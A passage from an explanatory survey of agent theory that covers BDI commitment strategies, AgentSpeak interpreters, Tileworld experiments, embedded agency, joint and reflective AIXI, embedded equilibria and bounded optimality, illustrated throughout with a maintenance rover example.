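- Under open-minded commitment, $X$ is $\text{BEL}(\varphi) \vee \neg\text{GOAL}(\text{optional}\ \Diamond\varphi)$: the agent believes it has succeeded or no longer has the goal.

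Suppose the rover intends to tag the pipe in room 2, but reaches the door and finds it locked. A service hatch also connects the rooms.

| Commitment | The hatch may be open | The hatch is shut too | The office cancels the job while the hatch may still be open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Tries the hatch | Keeps the intention | Keeps the intention |
| Single-minded | Tries the hatch | Drops the intention | Keeps the intention |
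| Open-minded | Tries the hatch | Drops the intention | Can drop the intention |

In every case, the rover must give up its plan to go through the door but can keep the larger intention that the plan served. Rao and Georgeff also describe a mixed agent that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means, so it can change what it is trying to achieve but does not keep reconsidering how to achieve it.

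Blind commitment can force a rover to hold a false belief. Intending something requires believing that it is possible, so a blindly committed rover can never accept that room 2 is out of reach. Another axiom rules out endless procrastination by requiring every intention to end eventually. The rover can drop its intention only when it believes it has succeeded, so it must eventually believe that it has tagged the pipe. If there is no way into the room, this belief is false, and no rover with accurate beliefs could satisfy the axioms.

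Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that their first theorems, like Cohen and Levesque's, hold whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. A further theorem shows that a single-minded agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal if it does only what it intends and its beliefs about future success survive each action. But this assumes a world with few surprises, since an unexpected obstacle such as a locked door can violate the second condition.

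### The interpreter cycle

Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky developed the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which put these ideas into a running program. Creel's 2005 thesis, *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, reports that PRS was first used to detect faults on NASA's Space Shuttle. AgentSpeak(L), a programming language that Anand Rao based on PRS and one of its successors, has a similar cycle.

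These systems usually do not construct plans from individual actions. The programmer writes a library of plans, each with a triggering event, a context in which it applies, and a body of steps. Two of the rover's plans might be:

```
+!tagged(room2) : at(room1) & not locked(door)
    <- cross_by_door; tag.

+!tagged(room2) : at(room1) & locked(door) & open(hatch)
    <- cross_by_hatch; tag.
```

The part before the colon is the trigger, here a new goal to tag the pipe. The context comes next, and the body follows the arrow. The interpreter then repeats a cycle:

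1. It collects new events, such as a percept or a request from the maintenance office.
2. It revises its beliefs, which are a list of simple facts.
3. It finds the plans whose trigger matches an event and whose context is true according to those beliefs.
4. It selects one and adds it to the agent's intentions. An intention is a stack of partly executed plans, with a plan for a subgoal on top of the plan that needs it.
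5. It picks an intention and executes one step of it.

At first the rover has no belief that the door is locked, so it adopts the first plan. Its attempt to cross fails, and the camera shows that the door is locked. If the system retries failed goals, as PRS does, the interpreter searches the library again and finds the plan that uses the hatch. The rover executes only one step per cycle, so it could also have responded to a fire alarm between the two attempts.

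The cycle is quick because the programmer has already done most of the means-ends reasoning. The drawback is that the basic interpreter does not look ahead. It checks that the hatch is open before sending the rover through, but it does not check that the rover will have enough charge left to apply the tag unless the programmer has included this in the context. A classical planner that represented the battery would check the charge when constructing the plan.

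### How often should an agent reconsider?

Bratman and colleagues left open how sensitive the override should be. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated world built for testing such questions. A robot moves around a grid and pushes tiles into holes while objects appear and disappear. Experimenters can adjust both the robot and its surroundings. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the best strategy for managing deliberation would depend largely on the environment.

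Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested how an agent's commitment to its plans affects its performance. They used a simplified Tileworld, in which the agent scored points by reaching holes before they vanished. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent, how long planning took, and how many steps the agent executed before it reconsidered its plan. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the points available. A "bold" agent finished its current plan before reconsidering, while a "cautious" one reconsidered after every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent too much time planning. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents could do better, because they abandoned hopeless plans and noticed new opportunities.

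A calculation with the rover shows the trade-off. Suppose the rover drives to each job in ten one-minute steps, and another job is always waiting. Each minute, the office has a fixed chance of cancelling the current job. A bold rover drives all the way before checking whether the job is still on. A cautious rover stops to check after each step, and switches to the next job if the current one is off. The table gives the average number of jobs completed per hour.

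| Rover | 1% chance of cancellation per minute | 20% chance of cancellation per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| Cautious, 6-second checks | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| Cautious, 30-second checks | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Told at once of any cancellation | 5.7 | 1.4 |

When checks are quick, the bold rover does better in the slow world and the cautious rover does better in the fast one, as in the Tileworld. When checks are slow, the bold rover does better in both, because too many jobs disappear while the cautious rover is checking. The last row shows an ideal override, which takes no time to run and interrupts the rover only when there is something worth reconsidering. Real overrides fall short of this, but the comparison suggests that choosing what triggers reconsideration may matter more than choosing how often to reconsider.

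### Forming, suspending and dropping goals

Work on goal reasoning addresses where goals come from and how an agent should manage them, which classical planning left out. *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila, 2013) collects eleven papers from a workshop on the subject.

Researchers often give a goal a life cycle, in which it might be inactive, active, suspended, satisfied or failed, instead of treating it as either present or absent. *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents* sets out rules for moving between such states. It covers accomplishment goals, such as tagging the pipe, and monitoring goals, such as keeping the battery above a given level. It was the first work to specify what aborting and suspending mean for all the common types of goal.

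Suspending, resuming and aborting a goal need their own rules because the agent may be partway through a plan for it. If the rover suspends its tagging job while its arm is around a pipe, it has to withdraw the arm safely and record where it stopped. When it resumes, it should check whether the plan still makes sense. If it aborts the job, it still has to withdraw the arm safely but can then discard the plan.

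Monitoring goals also fit awkwardly into the earlier logic. Rao and Georgeff's axiom against procrastination makes an agent drop every intention eventually, so the rover would at some point stop protecting its battery. They acknowledge this and suggest restricting the axiom to intentions to act.

A goal-reasoning rover could notice smoke in a corridor and adopt a goal to investigate, even though nobody asked it to. It would need some rule or preference, such as "investigate unexplained hazards", and that rule usually comes from the designer. So goal reasoning explains how particular goals arise during a job better than it explains where an agent's most basic goals come from.

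### The gap between the logics and the programs

The logics and the running systems share a vocabulary, but a program with a list labelled "beliefs" doesn't necessarily satisfy the axioms for belief. Rao and Georgeff (1995) responded to two criticisms of BDI research. The first was that it used the wrong number of attitudes. Decision theorists doubted that an agent needed all three of belief, desire and intention, while some researchers on groups of agents doubted that three were enough. The second was that the logics had no complete set of axioms, from which every valid formula would follow, and had little practical use.

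One problem is that possible worlds do not correspond to anything in the program. The rover's memory contains some facts and a stack of plans, but no set of branching worlds. Kaelbling and Rosenschein's definition of information avoids this problem by referring to the machine's internal states. Rao and Georgeff's agents also believe every logical truth and every consequence of their beliefs, which no program could work out.

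Commitment also differs. Suppose the rover finds both the door and the hatch shut but believes that a technician could let it in. A single-minded agent would keep its intention. In an AgentSpeak program with only the two plans above, neither plan would apply and the goal would fail. The programmer could add a plan for calling the technician, so the program's commitment strategy depends on which plans the programmer thought of rather than on a general axiom.

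Creel reports that Cohen and Levesque intended their theory as a specification for designers, not as a logic for agents to reason with. This answers the complaint that no robot could prove theorems about its own intentions fast enough. Creel considers the theory successful as a specification because it influenced both STEAM, Milind Tambe's architecture for teams of agents, and Nick Jennings's work on industrial robotics. But a specification is of limited use if nobody can check whether a program meets it, and influence on a design is much weaker than a proof that the design conforms.

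Other researchers started from the programs. Rao and Georgeff described an abstract interpreter that simplified the logic into something closer to PRS, and Rao later designed AgentSpeak(L) to narrow the gap further. *Engineering AgentSpeak(L)* gives a formal computational model of the language and identifies omissions in Rao's account. Once each cycle is precisely defined, researchers can use model checking to test automatically whether every possible run of a program satisfies a given formula. This reply is more convincing because its claims are about actual programs. However, "belief" and "intention" then mean particular data structures, which is less than Bratman or Cohen and Levesque had in mind.

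### Language models and changes to the agent itself

Some recent designs combine ideas from BDI with language models. *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026) proposes agents that repeatedly perceive, reason and act, and that may use a language model to reason. Its description of an agent draws on BDI among other sources. In its example, a buyer's agent asks suppliers for quotations and chooses between them, while the suppliers' agents pursue their own goals. The paper proposes that organisations "frame" such agents by restricting their knowledge and goals, partly because software that relies on language models is hard to test and debug. It is a manifesto that sets out a research programme, without evidence that the combination works, and it leaves the method of framing to engineers.

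In the rover's case, a language model could suggest calling the technician even though the plan library has no such plan, which would remove one of AgentSpeak's main weaknesses. An ordinary interpreter could still store the intentions, filter out incompatible suggestions and apply a commitment rule. If the language model did everything, the rover's plan might exist only as text in its history. The model could reread this text at every step, but no rule would specify when it had to keep to the plan and when it could drop it.

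Calvanese and colleagues also want their agents to improve by modifying themselves. BDI logics handle some of these changes easily, since an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions can all change over time. Rao and Georgeff's agents even have a small self-model, because they believe that they have the intentions they do have. But their commitment strategy is an axiom, true in every world in the model, and an agent in this logic believes everything that is true in every world. A single-minded rover is therefore certain that it will always be single-minded. Even when it considers overwriting its controller file, it cannot consider the possibility that the new controller will make it give up more easily.

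## The agent as part of the world it predicts

Neither AIXI nor the single-minded rover can consider changing how it chooses. According to Demski and Garrabrant, such gaps all arise because the standard models leave the agent out of the world it has to predict.

Demski and Garrabrant contrast two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he can treat as a function from button presses to pixels. He works out what each input would produce and chooses the best one. Emmy has no such function to work with because she is inside the world she is trying to change. Her choice is itself a fact about that world, and since she only ever makes one choice, it is unclear what it means to say that the others would have been worse. AIXI also resembles Alexei in that none of the environments it considers could contain it, because they are all computable and AIXI is not.

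They divide the difficulties of being Emmy into four problems:

- Decision theory. An embedded agent has to compare actions without a function from actions to outcomes, in a world that may contain copies of the agent or good predictors of it.
- Embedded world models. An agent smaller than its world cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it. Bayesian learning normally starts from a set of hypotheses that includes the true one, so many of its guarantees lapse. The agent also needs a way to handle logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what follows from things it already knows.
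- Robust delegation. An agent that builds a more capable successor, or improves itself, needs some assurance that the result will keep to the original goals, even though it may not understand what it has built.
- Subsystem alignment. An agent's parts can work at cross purposes. A part whose only goal is to make money may propose plans that wreck the larger goal, and a wide enough search might produce such a part by accident.

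These problems overlap a good deal. A rover that considers overwriting its controller file has to work out what would happen if it did, which is a decision problem, and whether to trust the new file, which is a delegation problem.

### The five-and-ten problem

Self-knowledge can make an agent fail at an easy choice. Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. If it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the five, it assigns probability zero to taking the ten. The usual formula for predicting the result of taking the ten divides by that probability and gives 0/0.

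An agent that uses logic instead of probabilities can do worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the five I get $x$, and if I take the ten I get $y$". If it proves such a sentence with $x > y$, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Let $P$ be the sentence "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0".

1. Suppose $P$ has a proof. A long enough search will find it, and the agent will take the five.
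2. The first half of $P$ is then true. The second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. So a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, and the agent can prove this about itself.
4. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if $P$ has a proof, then $P$ is true", it can also prove $P$.
5. So $P$ does have a proof, and the agent takes the five.

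More thinking does not help, because the proof is valid. The agent is right that taking the $10 "leads to" $0, but only because it never takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by having the agent take the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 by default. But the pattern also occurs without proofs, when an agent expects an action to go badly, avoids it, and so never gets the evidence that would correct the expectation.

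### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to make AIXI part of the world it predicts is to have it predict its own actions along with its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call their version of this joint AIXI. They found that other researchers generally assumed this approach would fail but had not proved it.

Ordinary AIXI considers programs that take its actions as input and print percepts. Joint AIXI considers programs that take no input and print the whole history, actions included. Up to a constant factor, the probability of a history is

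$$\xi(a_1 e_1 \dots a_t e_t) = \sum_{q \,:\, U(q) \text{ begins } a_1 e_1 \dots a_t e_t} 2^{-\ell(q)} ,$$

and the probability of the next percept is

$$\xi(e_t \mid h_{t-1} a_t) = \frac{\xi(h_{t-1} a_t e_t)}{\xi(h_{t-1} a_t)} .$$

Joint AIXI then plans for maximum expected reward, as AIXI does, using these predictions.

When an agent is part of the world it predicts, its own actions count as evidence about that world. Suppose two hypotheses about the rover have equal weight: either the building is damp and the rover looks with probability 0.9, or the building is dry and it looks with probability 0.3. When the rover chooses to look, the odds that the building is damp rise from even to three to one, before the camera has returned any data. An agent that evaluates actions this way follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news for the agent to learn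 it had taken.

Joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of them describes how it chooses. Because nothing useful is known in advance about its string of actions, Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst case, in which an adversary picks the string.

Joint AIXI was tested in one of the simplest possible environments, where the agent sends 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. A person would see the rule within a few steps. But for some infinite sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the correct reward never converges to 1, because it falls short by at least some fixed amount at infinitely many steps.

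Suppose the shortfall is 0.1. After 66 such steps, joint AIXI's probability for the whole run of correct replies is at most $0.9^{66}$, or just under 1 in 1,000, and it keeps falling towards zero. Ordinary AIXI does not have this problem because its hypotheses take the actions as given, so "repeat the input" is one short program that is right at every step whatever the actions are. If that program starts with a weight of 1/1,024, AIXI's probability for the whole run never falls below 1/1,024.

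Normalising $\xi$ removes the failure. The probabilities that $\xi$ gives to the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1, because some programs print the history so far and then nothing more. Normalisation divides each probability by their sum, so that they add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised version learns to predict any deterministic environment in AIXI's usual class, whatever the actions, as long as the interaction goes on forever. In the repeating environment, the probability of a wrong reply does go to zero, so the original failure must come from the probability given to programs under which the history stops.

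Researchers doubt that the result extends to environments with randomness, but the question is still open. The proof doesn't cover the rover, because its camera is wrong 20% of the time.

The negative result is also weaker than it looks, because the harmful strings must be uncomputable and joint AIXI, which chooses its own actions, may never produce one. In the repeating environment, the best policy is to send 1 every time, and the universal prior predicts a history of all 1s well. Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

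### The grain of truth

Joint AIXI lacks a "grain of truth", a term that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* takes from Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's work on game theory. A Bayesian agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give some positive weight to the process that generates the history. Its predictions of the whole future then converge to the true probabilities. As in Solomonoff's theorem, the total error is finite. If the true process starts with weight $w$, the total expected error, on the standard logarithmic measure, is at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits, which is 10 bits for a weight of 1/1,024. These results don't require a stable world, so the process can include other agents that are also learning.

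The condition is hard to meet when agents predict each other. Suppose two rovers share a building, and each has a list of policies that the other might follow. Rover 1 works out its best response to its list, but that response may not be on rover 2's list. Adding it there changes what rover 2 expects and so changes rover 2's best response, which may be missing from rover 1's list. Adding that response to rover 1's list changes rover 1's best response again. The rovers need a set of hypotheses that already contains the best responses to itself.

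AIXI's set of possible environments contains only those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that only increase. No program can approximate AIXI itself in this way, so an environment containing a second AIXI is not in the set, and the first AIXI may never learn to predict it.

### Reflective oracles

One solution gives the agent and its environments access to the same oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. An ordinary oracle is not enough. A halting oracle, for example, can determine whether any normal program will ever stop, but not whether every machine that consults the oracle will stop. That takes a stronger oracle, which has the same limitation, and so on without end. A reflective oracle can answer questions about machines that consult it. Each question has the form "Is the probability that machine $T$ outputs 1 greater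 than $p$?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

The random answers prevent paradoxes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives the example of a machine that asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong, because the machine would never output 1 if the oracle always answered yes and would always output 1 if it always answered no. If the oracle instead answers yes or no with equal probability, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the one case where the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved in 2015 that an oracle can be consistent in this way for all machines at once.

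With such an oracle, an agent can be one of the machines that it reasons about. A machine can estimate any probability it needs by querying the oracle with different values of $p$, and ten queries are enough to get within about 1/1,000. To choose between actions $a$ and $b$, with expected rewards $V_a$ and $V_b$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent can describe a machine that outputs 1 with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}(V_a - V_b)$ and ask whether this is more than 1/2. If it is, $a$ is better. If the two actions tie, the answer may be random, but either action is then equally good. So an agent that plans over all oracle machines is itself an oracle machine, and so is any environment of this kind with the agent inside it. The set of oracle machines therefore contains the best responses to its own members, which gives the grain of truth.

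Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, mainly because some reflective oracles are limit computable. Reflective AIXI therefore has an algorithm that can give a provisional answer whenever it is interrupted. No one has shown that AIXI in its usual form has such an algorithm.

One drawback of a reflective oracle is that, when a machine never outputs anything, the oracle must divide the missing probability between 0 and 1 arbitrarily. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* avoids this with the reflective universal inductor, whose oracle answers questions only about the agent's own overall predictions. But a machine can consult this oracle only a limited number of times for each symbol it prints, so these agents can only approximate the best plan.

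### Self-AIXI

Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed a different self-predicting agent in 2023. Self-AIXI has two sets of hypotheses, one about its environment and one about which policy it is itself running. It doesn't search through all future plans. At each step it takes the action

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\, Q(h_{t-1}, a) ,$$

where $Q(h_{t-1}, a)$ is the reward it expects if it takes $a$ now and afterwards behaves as its self-model predicts.

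An agent's self-model can determine which action it chooses. The rover in the earlier example has looked once, loses 0.05 per look, and gives one room a probability of 0.8, so reporting now is worth 0.80. If its self-model predicts that it will report after a second look whatever the reading, looking again is worth $0.80 - 0.05 = 0.75$, so it reports now. If the self-model instead predicts a third look whenever the first two readings conflict, looking again is worth $0.896 - 1.32 \times 0.05 = 0.83$, so it looks.

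Ideally, such an agent gradually learns to plan further ahead. It first improves on its self-model by looking one step ahead. As the self-model learns to predict these improvements, the next improvement builds on them and in effect looks two steps ahead, and so on. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI if its own policy is among its hypotheses and its self-model is not much worse at judging the situations that follow unusual actions than those that follow its normal ones. They left open the first condition, which reflective oracles can satisfy, and conjectured that the second holds for all reasonable sets of hypotheses.

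*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproves the conjecture. For any fixed number of planning steps, there is a computable environment and a choice of universal Turing machine for which the agent never converges to the best policy, even though it has a grain of truth. The rover can fail this way if it expects to report straight after a second look, because it then never takes one and never finds out what it would do when the readings conflict. It might learn this from the fact that it always looks at the start of a job, when the odds are also even, but only if its self-model treats the two situations alike. Agents avoid the problem if they plan further ahead as time goes on and their errors shrink to zero.

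Self-AIXI has a self-model, but keeps it separate from its world model. It learns about its policy only from its actions and about its environment only from its percepts. If the other rover in the building runs the same controller file, Self-AIXI cannot use what it learns about itself to predict that rover, or what it learns about that rover to predict itself.

### Beliefs over universes

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines joint AIXI's single set of hypotheses with a grain of truth. Each hypothesis is a "universe" $\lambda$, which gives probabilities both for the agent's next action and for the percept that follows. The agent's overall prediction $\rho$ is the weighted average over universes. When it acts, it updates the weights by

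$$w(\lambda \mid h_{t-1} a_t) = w(\lambda \mid h_{t-1})\, \frac{\lambda(a_t \mid h_{t-1})}{\rho(a_t \mid h_{t-1})} ,$$

and it updates them again in the same way when the percept arrives. One version of the agent plans over all policies and ignores what $\rho$ predicts about its own behaviour. Another looks a few steps ahead and, like Self-AIXI, relies on its self-model after that.

The twin prisoner's dilemma shows what difference this makes. Two rovers with identical controllers each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate (say, by leaving a shared charger early) or defect. The payoffs to each rover are:

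| | Other rover cooperates | Other rover defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Causal decision theory compares the effects of each action while holding fixed everything the action does not cause, including the other rover's choice. Defecting then earns one point more whichever action the other rover chooses, so both rovers defect and get 1 point each.

An embedded agent conditions on its own action. Let $\alpha$ be its probability that the other rover is an exact copy, which would make the same choice, and let $q$ be the probability that the other cooperates if it is not a copy. Then

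$$\begin{aligned}
V(\text{cooperate}) &= 2\alpha + 2(1-\alpha)q , \\
V(\text{defect}) &= \alpha + (1-\alpha)(1 + 2q) ,
\end{aligned}$$

and the difference is $2\alpha - 1$. The rover should cooperate if it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy, whatever $q$ is.

It can also learn this from experience. Suppose both rovers begin with $\alpha = 0.2$ and play repeatedly, caring only about the current round, so that neither has any reason to build a reputation. They start by defecting. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a policy defects for $k$ rounds against an opponent that does the same. If the rovers are copies, only one policy has to account for the record, and if they are not, two have to. After $k$ rounds, the probability that they are copies is therefore

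$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m_k} .$$

If $m_k$ is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after one, two and three rounds, this rises to 0.33, 0.45 and 0.56, and both rovers then switch permanently to cooperating. The outcome depends on the prior, because if $m_k$ never fell below 0.25, they would defect forever.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues that a prior in favor of short programs makes $\alpha$ large, because a program for a universe with two copies of a controller needs to specify the controller only once. It also proves that the universal prior links the agent's policy to its environment in this way for every choice of universal Turing machine, and that the link is arbitrarily strong for some pairs of policy and environment. This is a reason to expect some similarity between agents in general, but it doesn't establish how similar two particular rovers are.

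### Whether conditioning on one's own action is sound

The case for evidential reasoning here is that causal decision theory treats an action as an intervention from outside the system, whereas an embedded agent's deliberation is part of the system. On this view, the agent would only make its predictions worse by ignoring what its choice indicates about its twin.

But it can be a mistake to choose an action because it would be good news. Suppose rovers with failing batteries tend to look less often. A rover that conditions on its own action might take extra looks because looking would suggest that its battery is healthy, even though looking only drains the battery. The twin case seems different because the two controllers carry out the same computation, but the update rule for $w$ responds to any correlation between the agent's actions and the world that the prior allows, whatever its source.

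A dualistic agent that gave probability $\alpha$ to an environment that copies its action would switch to cooperation under the same conditions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* acknowledges this but replies that such an agent would be cooperating because it falsely believes that its choice causes the other's. The dualistic agent would also have no good reason to give the copying environment much weight, whereas the embedded agent can appeal to simplicity. This is a fair defence of the embedded model as an explanation, but the agent's behaviour alone would still not show which model is correct.

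### Embedded equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own policy. Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, because each rover could gain a point by defecting.

An embedded equilibrium drops the assumption that the other agents would keep their policies if one agent changed its own. All the agents share a "dependency distribution", which specifies how their policies might be related, and use it to predict what else would happen if an agent took an action that none of them actually takes. Each agent's policy must be the best one according to these predictions. In a subjective version, each agent has its own beliefs, provided that they correctly predict what actually happens.

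This requires a way to condition on an action that has probability zero. If both rovers always cooperate, the probability that one defects given that the other does is 0/0. The solution is to give mutual defection a small probability $\epsilon$ and mutual cooperation the rest. If one rover defects, the other then defects with probability $\epsilon/\epsilon = 1$. This probability stays at 1 as $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero, so defecting would earn 1 and cooperating earns 2.

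The answer depends on which case is assigned $\epsilon$. If it were the case where one rover defects and the other still cooperates, defecting would earn 3 and cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium. Assigning $\epsilon$ to the case where both defect is easy to defend for identical twins, but the definition of the equilibrium doesn't determine which case to choose when the rovers' controllers are similar but not identical.

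The same difficulty affects what a single agent learns. Suppose the rover can use a charger that gives 5 units or one that gives 10. It is almost certain that it lives in a universe where it always uses the first, and it assigns a one-in-a-million probability to a universe where it uses the second and gets nothing. Conditioning on using the second charger rules out the likely universe, where that action has probability zero, and leaves only the unlikely one. The rover concludes that the better charger would give it nothing, so it keeps using the first. This is the five-and-ten problem again, though here the rover never divides by zero or makes an arithmetic error.

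*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that for any environment and any deterministic policies, however bad, some beliefs make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. As with Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, the agents need only believe that any departure from their policies would turn out terribly. This matters because the paper's main convergence theorem leads to subjective embedded equilibria. In repeated games where everyone sees all the moves and knows the payoffs, agents that share the same prior also approach non-subjective embedded equilibria. In other settings, the theorem guarantees good predictions of the agents' actions but very little about the quality of those actions.

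### A formal list of requirements

An appendix to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* sets out what a Bayesian theory of embedded agents should provide. For a single agent, it asks for a set of policies, a set of environments, a set of universes and a prior over the universes, such that:

1. The policies include every computable policy.
2. The environments include every computable environment.
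3. The universes include every computable probability distribution over histories.
4. Any of the policies, acting in any of the environments, produces one of the universes.
5. The policies include an agent that plans using the weighted average over all the universes.

The last two requirements are difficult to satisfy together. Joint AIXI fails because it plans over universes that a program can approximate from below, but its own policy, combined with even a computable environment, may produce a universe outside that set. A version for several agents also requires that when the policies of some agents are fixed, the environment left for the others is still in the set. Both kinds of oracle meet all the requirements, although with the reflective universal inductor the agents only approximate the best plan.

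The list doesn't cover everything in Demski and Garrabrant's survey. The appendix sets aside the possibility that an agent's policy may be "self-modified by the agent, or modified by the environment". This is a large omission for the rover, because its controller file can be changed in both ways. A universe can assign any probabilities to the rover's later actions, so $\rho$ could in principle predict how the rover would behave after a technician replaced the file. But the theorems about the rover's choices assume that it applies the same planning rule forever, so the theory gives no guidance on whether the rover should permit such a change.

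### The objection from unbounded computation

All the agents here that have a grain of truth get it from an oracle, which no physical machine could contain. Demski and Garrabrant objected that AIXI is computationally more powerful than its environment. Reflective oracles remove that difference by making the environment more powerful, but the original difficulty was that the agent is small. A rover with a few gigabytes of memory still cannot store one accurate hypothesis about its building, let alone hypotheses about infinitely many universes. Reflective oracles therefore do little to solve the second of the four problems.

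Wyeth and Hutter call this limitation serious. The algorithm they value in reflective AIXI improves with time, but nobody can tell how close a provisional answer is to the final one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adds that any practical approximation will probably lose the grain of truth, and that nobody yet knows whether the benefits of that property would fade gradually or disappear. It draws a comparison with language models, which can also predict actions and observations as a single sequence. But these models learn by gradual adjustment on batches of data, not by exact Bayesian updating, and it is an open question whether such training can approximate the ideal.

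The oracle also solves part of the prediction problem for the agents. Two rovers predict each other consistently because they consult the same oracle, whose answers are already consistent with one another. Rovers from different manufacturers, however, would have no reason to share an oracle.

The idealisation is still useful for questions of consistency. The liar machine and the proofs built on similar reasoning show that, in principle, an agent can hold accurate beliefs about a world that contains it, and mutual prediction need not lead to an endless regress. A theory of limited agents can start from these results.

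The objection is strongest for self-improvement. A real rover might replace its controller because the new one plans faster or needs less memory, and an agent with unlimited computation gains nothing from either. Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how reflective AIXI would treat repeated self-improvement. They mention more radical departures from AIXI, including Orseau and Ring's space-time embedding and a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism. However, they doubt that the most extreme form of space-time embedding assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence.

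## The agent as a computation carried out by its environment

Reflective AIXI and related models let an agent compute for any length of time without using up resources. A real rover's processor drains its battery, and its surroundings change while it computes. If the battery runs flat or someone wipes the disk, the computation stops. Some researchers therefore include memory, running time and survival in the definition of an agent, rather than leaving them as engineering problems to solve later.

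### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian start with running time and distinguish several standards of rationality. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, without delay. A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the action that was best when it began computing, though in chess it might take $10^{50}$ times too long. A metalevel rational agent also chooses what to compute, weighing the benefit of each calculation against the time it takes. But making that choice also takes computation, and is often harder than solving the original problem.

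Their own standard, bounded optimality, applies to programs instead of actions:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) .$$

$M$ is the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs it can run, and $\mathbf{E}$ is a set of environments with a probability for each. $V$ is the expected utility when $M$ runs program $l$. A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so a best one always exists. The best program may sometimes choose a bad action, but no other program does better on average.

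Suppose the rover has to plan a route to the leaking pipe, and each second of computing uses charge worth 0.005. It could have any of three planners, which differ in speed and in the probability that their route works. The last two columns give that probability minus the value of the charge used.

| Planner | Time | Probability that the route works | Net value | Net value on a processor three times as fast |
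|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 s | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Medium | 10 s | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Thorough | 60 s | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

The rover should use the medium planner, although the thorough one finds better routes. If it had a faster processor that drew the same power, it should use the thorough one. Russell and Subramanian prove the general rule for programs built from ready-made procedures. Suppose procedure $i$ has quality $q_i$ and takes time $t_i$, and each unit of time reduces utility by a fixed amount $c$. The best program then runs only the procedure with the highest $q_i - ct_i$.

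Uncertain deadlines make things more complicated. In one of their examples, three procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. With a known deadline at 10 seconds, the best program runs the third and scores 0.7. If the deadline could instead arrive at any moment in those 10 seconds, the third procedure finishes in time with probability only 0.3 and is worth 0.21. Running the first and then the second, and using the better finished answer when the deadline arrives, is worth $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. (The second alone is worth the same.)

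The exact best program can change with small details of the hardware, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if, on a machine some constant factor faster, it does at least as well as any program on the original machine once the environment is complex enough. A designer who doesn't know the deadline can meet this standard by running, in turn, the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. The runs up to and including the first one longer than the real deadline take less than four times that deadline in total, so a machine four times as fast finishes them in time.

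Bounded optimality does not count the computation needed to find the program, which could be far more than running it takes. Leaving this out is reasonable if a manufacturer finds the program once for thousands of rovers, but less reasonable if a rover has to find a better program for itself while running on battery power.

### Planning while time passes

A planner often has several unfinished plans and has to decide which to work on. *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two plans that each need five more minutes of computation and both expire in six. If the planner divided its time equally, it would finish neither, so it should spend nearly all its time on one plan.

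Sometimes the agent has to act before it has a complete plan. In another example, an agent has 30 minutes to reach an airport terminal. A train leaves in six minutes, but completing the train plan takes eight, so an agent that must finish planning before it acts cannot catch the train. The taxi plan works only if planning it takes four minutes instead of eight and paying the driver takes one minute instead of ten. Each of these shorter times has probability 0.5, so such an agent succeeds with probability 0.25.

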